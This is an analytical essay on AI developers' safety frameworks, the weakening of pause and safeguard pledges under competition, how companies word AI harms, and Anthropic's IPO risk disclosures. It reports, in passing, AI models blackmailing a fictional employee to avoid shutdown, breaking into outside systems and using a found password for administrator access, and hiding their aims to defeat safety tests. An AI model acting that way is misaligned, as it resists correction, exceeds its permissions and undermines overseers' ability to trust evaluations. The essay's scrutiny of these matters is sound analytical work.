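Suppose every developer considers a 5% rise in total risk too small to matter. Ten times in succession, one of them loosens its safeguards and raises the risk by 5% from the level at which the previous one left it. The result is

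1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

so total risk has risen by about 63%. If the chance of catastrophe was 2% at the start, it is now about 3.3%, although no single decision added more than 0.16 percentage points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and many others respond at once.

A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If developers agreed that total risk must never exceed its starting level by more than 10%, the second loosening would break the rule, because two increases of 5% make 10.25%. Developers do use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, measures how much a model helps a novice make biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline prevents OpenAI from treating a model as harmless merely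 because its competitors' models are equally dangerous, but it doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be once a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor sets a minimum that falls whenever the competitor's safeguards get weaker. If the competitor blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 55% and still keep its promise. Only OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase in risk would prevent this.

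### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause alone

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". According to PC Gamer, the original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

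Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason is the fear that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, one board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

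Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their standard.

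It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But its firm promises don't cover a close race against careless competitors, which is probably the most dangerous case.

The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors. OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic now has a firm duty to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases its policy allows it to go ahead.

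Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The question is awkward for Anthropic because influencing other developers is one of its main reasons for being at the frontier.

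In Anthropic's defence, it did not lower any existing safeguard, a point that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses even though its authors' initial reaction to the update was "rather negative". Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and promised to match a competitor's safeguard if it worked better and cost about the same. If the company would have broken its old pledge under pressure, the new policy gives the public a more accurate idea of what it will do. But Anthropic withdrew a potentially very expensive promise before the situation it feared had occurred.

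OpenAI has since shown that a company can pause alone, at least briefly. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* in August 2026. One of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic's old pledge could have required a much longer pause.

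### What a company should announce

Anthropic has the more detailed rules on what to tell the public. They apply if Anthropic decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and goes ahead partly because other developers pose risks anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role", the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. However, Anthropic decides whether the risk is high and whether the role is major.

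A company that loosens a safeguard should also tell readers which one it weakened, by how much and from what date. It should give its evidence about the competitor's model. It should estimate total risk before and after the change, measuring both against the same fixed baseline so that earlier loosenings count. It should also say when it will restore the safeguard. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's old one set a date or condition for doing so, so a brief lapse by one competitor could lower standards permanently.

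If a company publicly named a competitor's dangerous and poorly guarded model, criminals would learn which one to use. The company can therefore reasonably give the name and the evidence to a regulator or independent auditor first. It can still announce that it has loosened its own safeguards without describing how to exploit the change.

No developer appears to have announced that it loosened a safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* compares its risks with other developers', but that is different from lowering a safeguard because of the comparison. OpenAI's silence is mildly reassuring because it promised to announce such a change, and its recent decisions have been more cautious. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, that it paused training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own standards. Silence from Meta, Microsoft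 or Amazon means much less because their clauses don't promise an announcement.

OpenAI may yet change its promise, since it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still cited the April 2025 version when it classified Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, has no clause about loosening safeguards in response to competitors and no promise to announce doing so. Readers of the rewritten *Preparedness Framework* should check whether OpenAI has kept the clause and the promise to tell the public when it uses it.

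## Which harms developers name and how they word them

Critics often complain that AI developers admit to minor harms, such as wrong answers and lost jobs, and keep quiet about the worst ones. Developers' full documents support this complaint less well than the individual quotations that critics can easily find. If the complaint were true, a promise to announce a loosened safeguard would be of little use, because the public wouldn't know what the safeguard was for.

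### The parenthesis in "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Sam Altman published OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful models and learn from each one. It conceded that the balance between the benefits and harms of doing so could shift, and gave examples of the harms in parentheses: "empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruptions, and accelerating an unsafe race". OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if that happened.

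The harms in that list are worded so broadly that readers can picture whichever version they already believe in. None of them sounds like the end of humanity. A malicious actor might be a spammer, and societies have survived economic disruption before. But a malicious actor might also be a terrorist with a biological weapon, and an unsafe race might end with a system that nobody controls.

The sentence just before the list is much graver. OpenAI noted that some people in the field think the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are fictitious, and replied that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Near the end of the essay it warned that a misaligned superintelligent system "could cause grievous harm to the world" and described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside". Quoting only the parenthesis therefore misrepresents the essay. But OpenAI never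 mentioned death or extinction in it, and a promise to act "as if" a risk were existential is not an estimate of that risk. OpenAI also put its description of what a superintelligent system could do under the heading "The long term", well away from its plans for the next few models.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) objected to this timing. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. He granted that every bit of warming does damage, while early chatbots may hurt hardly anyone. But he argued that even harmless chatbots use up the time researchers need to learn how to control later systems. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave those researchers eight years instead of twenty, though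 Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. If he is right, OpenAI presented an unsafe race as a future possibility when it was already contributing to one.

Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of AI that people can't control. Soares later published his comments alongside Altman's changes. He found the sentence with the parenthesis too vague to understand and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman changed only the ending, so that OpenAI promised to change "our plans around continuous deployment" instead of "our plans". This narrowed the promise, and OpenAI still did not describe what would trigger it.

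Altman also added "societal disruption" to the draft's warning about "misuse and drastic accidents". Soares thought accidents were far more dangerous than misuse, but OpenAI did not rank them. He answered "hooray" to the passage about existential risk, but he doubted that OpenAI would act on it and feared that the company was on course to get everyone killed. Soares's readers disagreed about the essay. One thought OpenAI was ready to stop releasing models if things went badly, while another found Altman alarmingly blasé.

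### What ordinary model cards contain

The complaint fits the average model card much better than it fits Altman's essay. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined the cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model for others to download. They found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 (14%) of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. About 85% of these sections contained no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained substantive information about risk.

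Rao and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out each risk and sort it into one of seven categories. The model classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. They checked 50 risks by hand and agreed with the model's classification for 84% of them. They compared the results with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that volunteers compile from news reports.

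| Kind of harm | Share of risks that developers mention | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

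Developers wrote mostly about faults they could see while building and testing a model. They rarely mentioned criminal misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the reported incidents. Less than 1% of the risks they named involved an AI system pursuing its own goals. Many of their warnings were too vague to be useful, such as that a model "makes mistakes". The incident figures are also biased, because journalists miss slow or private harms and can't report catastrophes that haven't happened.

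Rao and colleagues don't break the figures down by company, but the handful of frontier developers can't have written more than a small fraction of nearly half a million cards, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its leading models for download on the site that hosts the cards. Many of the models are modified copies of other models, and the researchers suspect that their makers often reuse the original risk section. The 85% figure is good evidence that model cards often fail as a form of disclosure, but very weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI hides.

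### What five frontier developers name, and where

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects public statements about extreme risk made by companies and their leaders up to 3 June 2026. The table combines its findings with the same companies' help pages and safety frameworks.

| Developer | Harms in company publications | Harms its leaders name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Invented references (help page); "potentially catastrophic" superintelligence (2025 post); AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled" (2026 policy proposals) | Altman: "lights out for all of us" (2023); a future that is "impressive but manageable" (2025) |
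| Anthropic | Invented quotations (help page); loss of human control (June 2026 essay) | Amodei: mass unemployment, biological weapons, loss of control, and a roughly 25% chance of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind and Google | Manipulation and misalignment (safety framework) | Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive: deceptive models, and superintelligence that may be hard to control. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive: the digital divide, changes to jobs, and "missing out" |
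| Meta | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control (safety framework) | Mark Zuckerberg: biological weapons, and powerful AI in untrustworthy hands |
| xAI | No general communication about extreme risks, apart from its safety framework | Elon Musk: AI "could kill us all" |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also warn users on screen that their chatbots can make mistakes. So someone who only uses a chatbot will learn about the smallest harms but not the largest, which its makers discuss in interviews. The contrast is sharpest at xAI. Musk had an interest in making a rival's technology sound dangerous when he gave his warning to jurors in his lawsuit against Altman, but he had already called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014.

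Companies have also changed their messages. Meta used to be the most dismissive of the five. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and its president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic", according to the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. LeCun left in November 2025, and Meta has since given catastrophic risk more space. Altman has moved the other way since 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, when he thought AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world.

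Alexandr Wang described the harms of AI differently after he moved to Meta. Before he took charge of the company's work on superintelligence, he co-wrote a paper warning that such systems could help rogue actors to "engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure". At Meta, he argued that people won't choose the company to build their personal AI "if we're not doing it responsibly". The harm in the second statement is that Meta loses customers. He may well still believe the first statement, but a Meta user who heard only the second would not guess that he does.

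### How wording can weaken a warning

A developer can name a very serious harm and still leave readers unsure who would cause it or how worried they should be, sometimes through grammar alone. In a 2026 essay quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Amodei wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The passive verb leaves out who is handing over that power, and Anthropic is one of the companies doing so. OpenAI similarly wrote "If AGI is successfully created" in a 2023 essay, although it named itself as the creator elsewhere in the essay, writing "as we create successively more powerful systems". One passive verb doesn't establish a writer's motives, but readers can check whether a company names itself when it describes the benefits and leaves itself out when it describes the harm.

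Another habit is to attach a condition to the danger, typically "if not developed responsibly". Rao and colleagues found a version that shifts the duty to the customer, in which a developer warned that its model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, put the condition on the benefits instead. "If we get this right", the two OpenAI leaders wrote, AI can bring greater opportunity for the many. In each case the writer leaves out how likely the condition is, and what could happen to a developer who is careful and fails anyway. The total risk has two parts:

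total risk = (chance of careless development × chance of harm if careless) + (chance of careful development × chance of harm if careful)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that development has a 30% chance of being careless, which would lead to disaster 20% of the time, and a 70% chance of being careful, which would lead to disaster 5% of the time. The total risk is 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%. A company that warns only about carelessness leaves out the 3.5% that comes from careful development. This is more than a third of the total risk, and the company can't avoid it by keeping its promises.

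Developers also write "AI" where they could write "our model". In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "AI will introduce new risks", which leaves out that OpenAI is one of the companies introducing them. A commenter on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* made the same point more harshly, arguing that people who call AGI an existential risk really mean that OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies are the risk. The general word is sometimes right, as when Amodei fears that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, since no single model would do that. But CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes an Anthropic team that tests whether each new version of Claude could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. With that evidence, Anthropic can tell readers about Claude specifically,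 which is more informative than a sentence about "AI".

A grave harm can look ordinary when it is listed beside a mild one. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous." Boredom and danger call for different responses, and readers can't tell which worries OpenAI more. The parenthesis from 2023 has the same fault, since a government might accept some economic disruption in return for cheaper medicine but would not accept a biological attack.

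The most important omission is usually the probability of harm. Altman and Pachocki mention "catastrophic risk" once, as something an international organisation should help to reduce, and don't estimate it. Other leaders have given figures. Amodei's is roughly 25%, and Musk said in 2024 that there was a "10-20% chance" that AI "goes bad". Musk's figure is of little use without knowing what "goes bad" includes, or by when. Amodei has been more precise about progress than about danger. He is 90–95% sure that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, but the index records no comparable date for his 25%.

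Some critics have asked the laboratories for a wide numerical range, with reasons. Developers can reply that a number would look more scientific than it is, which is a good argument against a single precise figure but not against such a range.

### Different messages for different audiences

In early June 2026, OpenAI described the dangers of AI in two different ways. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), written for American policymakers, refers to "national security and public safety challenges". Five days later, Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also mentioned catastrophic risk, but a hurried reader would probably remember only the comparison to electricity.

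ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accused OpenAI and Anthropic that month of doing this on purpose. Anthropic had just written that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI had endorsed international coordination that could include slowing down. Newspapers reported that the companies wanted a pause, but ControlAI pointed out that neither had called for one. It argued that they make vague statements about danger to please worried employees and politicians, and optimistic ones for investors, so that each audience thinks the company is on its side.

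ControlAI cited a CNN interview with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about AI systems that build their successors. It claimed that when asked about the downside, Clark avoided the subject of losing control and talked about how people could verify and trust such systems. A reader checked the interview and found that Clark had ended the same answer by talking about loss of control. He had also talked about easing off the accelerator, which ControlAI left out. Other readers objected that a person can sincerely be excited about the benefits and afraid of the risks, and that Anthropic had at least committed to organising discussions on coordination and publishing the results.

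These replies seriously weaken the claim that Clark was hiding the danger. They do less to answer the complaint about vagueness, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Future of Life Institute observed that the companies supported a pause only if many developers in several countries stopped together, and that none of them had explained what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A proposal that vague could win approval from both a worried reader and an optimistic investor.

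Some apparent double messages have simpler explanations. Hassabis and Pichai work for the same parent company and may disagree. Altman urged the Senate in 2023 to require licences for powerful AI, then told the same audience in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to a change of opinion in Washington. The strongest evidence of a double message would be the same person giving two groups incompatible accounts of the same risk at about the same time. Anthropic, at least, repeated its gravest warning to investors in its prospectus.

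### Whether talk of extinction is marketing

Other critics make the opposite charge, that developers talk too much about extinction. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who argued that OpenAI wants to look exciting and innovative but would not be believed if it simply said so. By admitting that its products might take over the world, Chau argued, the company sounds modest while advertising their power. Alexander wasn't sure whether this was too cynical.

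Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics". He thinks AI's influence over how people think and vote is the more urgent danger. He also believes large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. These companies may have a commercial interest in exaggerating the danger, but Mensch also has one in playing it down, because Mistral is a smaller competitor and received the lowest safety score of the nine companies in the index.

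The best evidence against the marketing theory is that some developers warned about AI before they had AI products to sell. Musk was warning about it nine years before he founded xAI, and OpenAI's founders presented the company in 2015 as a project to prevent AI from destroying the world, long before it had a chatbot. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the companies' leaders. The theory about regulation fits Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for licences, but not his 2025 testimony, in which he opposed government approval.

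Sincere warnings can still be good for business. CBS News described a test in which Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional company, learned from emails that it was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic disclosed this itself, which a company hiding unflattering results would not have done. It also said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies had resorted to blackmail, and that after some changes Claude no longer did. Customers therefore heard that the danger was real, that competitors shared it and that Anthropic had dealt with it. Amodei tells people who call this theatre that they can check some of his claims now and will have to wait for the others. He is right, and outsiders should give much more weight to the claims they can check now.

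The charge of distraction is separate, because even an honest warning could draw attention away from present harms. Legislators, for example, have limited time for hearings.

Developers' attention is limited too, so discussing extinction may crowd out more immediate harms such as fraud. This is unlikely to have happened on Hugging Face, where developers barely mentioned either. The suspicion has more support among frontier developers. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves before their suicides. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and Pachocki, was published during this litigation and discusses concentrated power and catastrophic risk but not self-harm. Lawyers may have advised against mentioning it, and OpenAI discusses such risks elsewhere.

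### Where the complaint holds

Leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, name the worst harms, as does Musk personally. Even Max Tegmark, who accuses developers of "sprinting toward a cliff", says they acknowledge "the great risks of artificial superintelligence", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On-screen notices, most of the cards on Hugging Face, and Pichai's speeches largely mention only minor dangers.

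A stronger complaint is that developers describe the largest harms in the least specific language. A chatbot user can learn that the program invents references and can check one, but someone who reads that AI poses a catastrophic risk usually can't find out which company's model would cause it, how it would happen, how likely the company thinks it is, or what would make the company stop. The essays also tend to leave out the harms in between, such as fraud and self-harm, which can ruin lives and are common enough for developers to count.

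## What AI companies tell investors about danger

Anthropic's prospectus includes some of the harms that developers tend to leave out of their essays. The company warns investors that Claude might influence people at risk of suicide or self-harm, and that children who get round Claude's minimum age of 18 may be easier to manipulate, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic may well have wanted to be thorough, but its lawyers also had a financial reason to include these harms, because a company that leaves an important danger out of a prospectus may have to compensate the people who bought its shares.

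### The duty to list risks

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires companies that sell shares to the American public to discuss the "material factors" that make the investment risky and to explain concisely how each one affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any business. If the risk section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages near the front of the filing. In a very long filing, that summary is a good place to start, because it shows which dangers the company considers the main ones.

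A danger can be material even if it will probably never happen. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company has to describe the danger but doesn't have to publish the probability.

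The penalties for leaving something out are severe. Investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was false or misleading about a material fact when it took effect. They don't need to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriting banks may also have to pay, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

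Lawyers tend to include every risk, because adding a paragraph costs almost nothing and omitting one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors get a fuller list, but it may give a remote danger as much space as a likely one and say only that each "could" happen.

### When "could" means "already has"

Even a full list of risks can mislead if the company describes something that has already happened only as a possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because a warning about possible future breaches could mislead readers who didn't know about the fault Google had already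 found. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Facebook made a similar mistake with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook knew about the misuse in 2015 but kept warning investors that such misuse might occur. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over the warnings, even though the scandal had not yet hurt Facebook's business when it issued them.

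Other courts have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as statements about the future that investors shouldn't read as a report on the present. In 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without ruling, so the courts still disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule applies.

Both cases concerned periodic reports, where investors must show intent or recklessness to win a fraud claim. A company selling shares for the first time faces more legal risk if it misleadingly says that something "could" happen, because Section 11 doesn't require investors to prove intent or recklessness.

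### Why the warnings mainly serve shareholders

Many of these warnings have an odd tone because Item 105 requires a company to explain how a disaster would affect the company, but not how it would affect the victims. Anthropic, for example, tells investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to an AP report published by KSAT.

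Extinction fits this system especially badly. Suppose $100 of Anthropic shares will be worth $130 on average if humanity survives, and $100 of government bonds will be worth $105. If humanity dies out, both are worth nothing. With a probability of extinction p, the expected values are

shares: (1 − p) × $130

bonds: (1 − p) × $105

The shares are the better buy whether p is 1% or 50%, so an investor who cares only about returns doesn't need to know p, although a legislator would. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

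Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to its closing announcement of 20 November (Anthropic (2026)). Direct Message News reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) that the price rose 17% on the first day of trading. Buyers may not have believed the prospectus's warning, or may have believed it and seen no financial reason to act on it.

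Investors do have a financial reason to care about smaller catastrophes. If someone used Claude in a deadly attack, lawsuits and new laws might ruin Anthropic while most other companies survived, so shareholders and the public both want to know how likely such an attack is. But their interests still differ, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the victims could lose much more.

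Investors must also bring a Section 11 claim within three years of the offering, so they couldn't sue in 2031 over a danger that Anthropic understated in 2026 but that had only just become apparent. People who own no shares can't bring such a claim at all. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", as the company explains on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Non-shareholders harmed by Claude would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

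### AI in companies' annual reports

Publicly traded companies update their risk factors every year in a report called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies, covering five years. The study used keywords to find passages about AI risk and analysed their content.

The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 reports. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as breaking a new AI law or losing customers to a rival that uses AI better. They also paid more attention over time to dangers that affect other people, including cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. But many of their disclosures were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

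The increase shows that lawyers now regard AI as important enough to mention, but it is poor evidence that companies understand the danger better. A company that lists AI as a competitive risk may even be warning that it will use too little AI. Most of the companies in the study use AI rather than develop it, so the study reveals little about frontier developers. The largest publicly traded developers, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, earn so much from other products that a danger has to be very large before it matters to the company as a whole.

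### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, in a filing called a Form S-1. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in that section, against 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Risk sections have grown since Meta went public in 2012, so the comparison makes Anthropic look more unusual than it is. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's section also concerns ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power.

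The risks Anthropic describes in its SEC filing are more unusual than the length of the risk section. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without appropriate safeguards. It adds that AI systems could act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention, because of misalignment, badly specified goals or "self-preserving behaviors".

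Another passage repeats a common claim in developers' essays, that AI is dangerous if people don't develop it responsibly. But here Anthropic also concedes that its own precautions may fail, writing that there is "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*). Lawyers put similar words in almost every prospectus, but these correct a weakness in the essays, which rarely mention that a careful developer could also cause a disaster.

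Readers can use the Alphabet and Facebook cases to sort the rest into what Anthropic admits has happened and what it says might happen. The table draws on ABC News, Mills, Nolan and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

| Danger | What Anthropic says has happened | What it says could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons | Someone uses a model to cause great harm |
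| Weak safeguards | People have got round its safeguards | They do so again, or the safeguards fail |
| Break-ins by models | Four models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests | Such behaviour has worse consequences as models gain autonomy |
| Concealment | Models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
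| Reliance on Claude | Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research | Misaligned behaviour damages that research or later models |

Anthropic passes the test on most of these points. It disclosed to investors that, in one of the break-ins, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. It also said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.

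Journalists disagree about whether Anthropic described blackmail-like behavior as something its models have already done or as a future risk. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic presented this as a concern about future systems and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. They may be describing different passages. The difference matters because Claude had already behaved this way in Anthropic's blackmail test. If Anthropic had mentioned only future models, an investor could have complained that it presented a known result as hypothetical, although the result was public and came from a fictional scenario.

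The admission about concealment is probably the most important in the table. If models get better at hiding their aims, a good test result becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe, and Anthropic may not be able to tell how much weaker.

Anthropic also warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Investors will read this as a threat to Anthropic's finances. It is also one of the most useful disclosures in the filing for everyone else, because victims or taxpayers will bear any costs that neither the company nor its insurers can pay.

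Anthropic lists both going too fast and going too slowly as business risks. In a passage quoted by Mills, it says its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes the company as saying that those measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who don't adopt them. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may not keep up.

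### What changed before the shares went on sale

Anthropic revised the document for months before publishing it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company amended its confidential draft five times. During this process, SEC staff can ask a company to say more about its risks. At least one warning seems to have become slightly more specific. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, quotes the draft as warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. The public filing, as quoted by Nolan, says this could happen "both within and between countries" and could also "erode trust". The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company some weeks after the offering, and these should show whether its staff asked about dangers to the public or only about the accounts.

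The most significant known change came on 2 November, a week after publication. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it could trigger extra safety rules under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This warning is much more informative than another statement that something "could" happen, because outsiders can later check whether Anthropic met the definition. However, "imminently" doesn't specify a date, and Rijo mentions no figures from the internal estimates behind the warning.

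Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic says that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Together, the two warnings mean that the company expects to cross an important threshold soon and may not notice when it does.

Anthropic filed further amendments on 10 and 17 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the first set a price range and disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, almost all for computing. The cover of the 17 November version states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), which said a final prospectus would follow. Section 11 applies to the document as it stood on the effective date, so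 Anthropic could not have relied on its October text if it had learned of a new danger in November.

### The missing probability

Anthropic very probably didn't give a probability of catastrophe or extinction in the filing. It would have been the most quotable number in the document, but ABC News, CBS News, Mills and Nolan all picked out the most alarming passages and none of them quotes one. Mowshowitz doesn't include one in his ten main points either.

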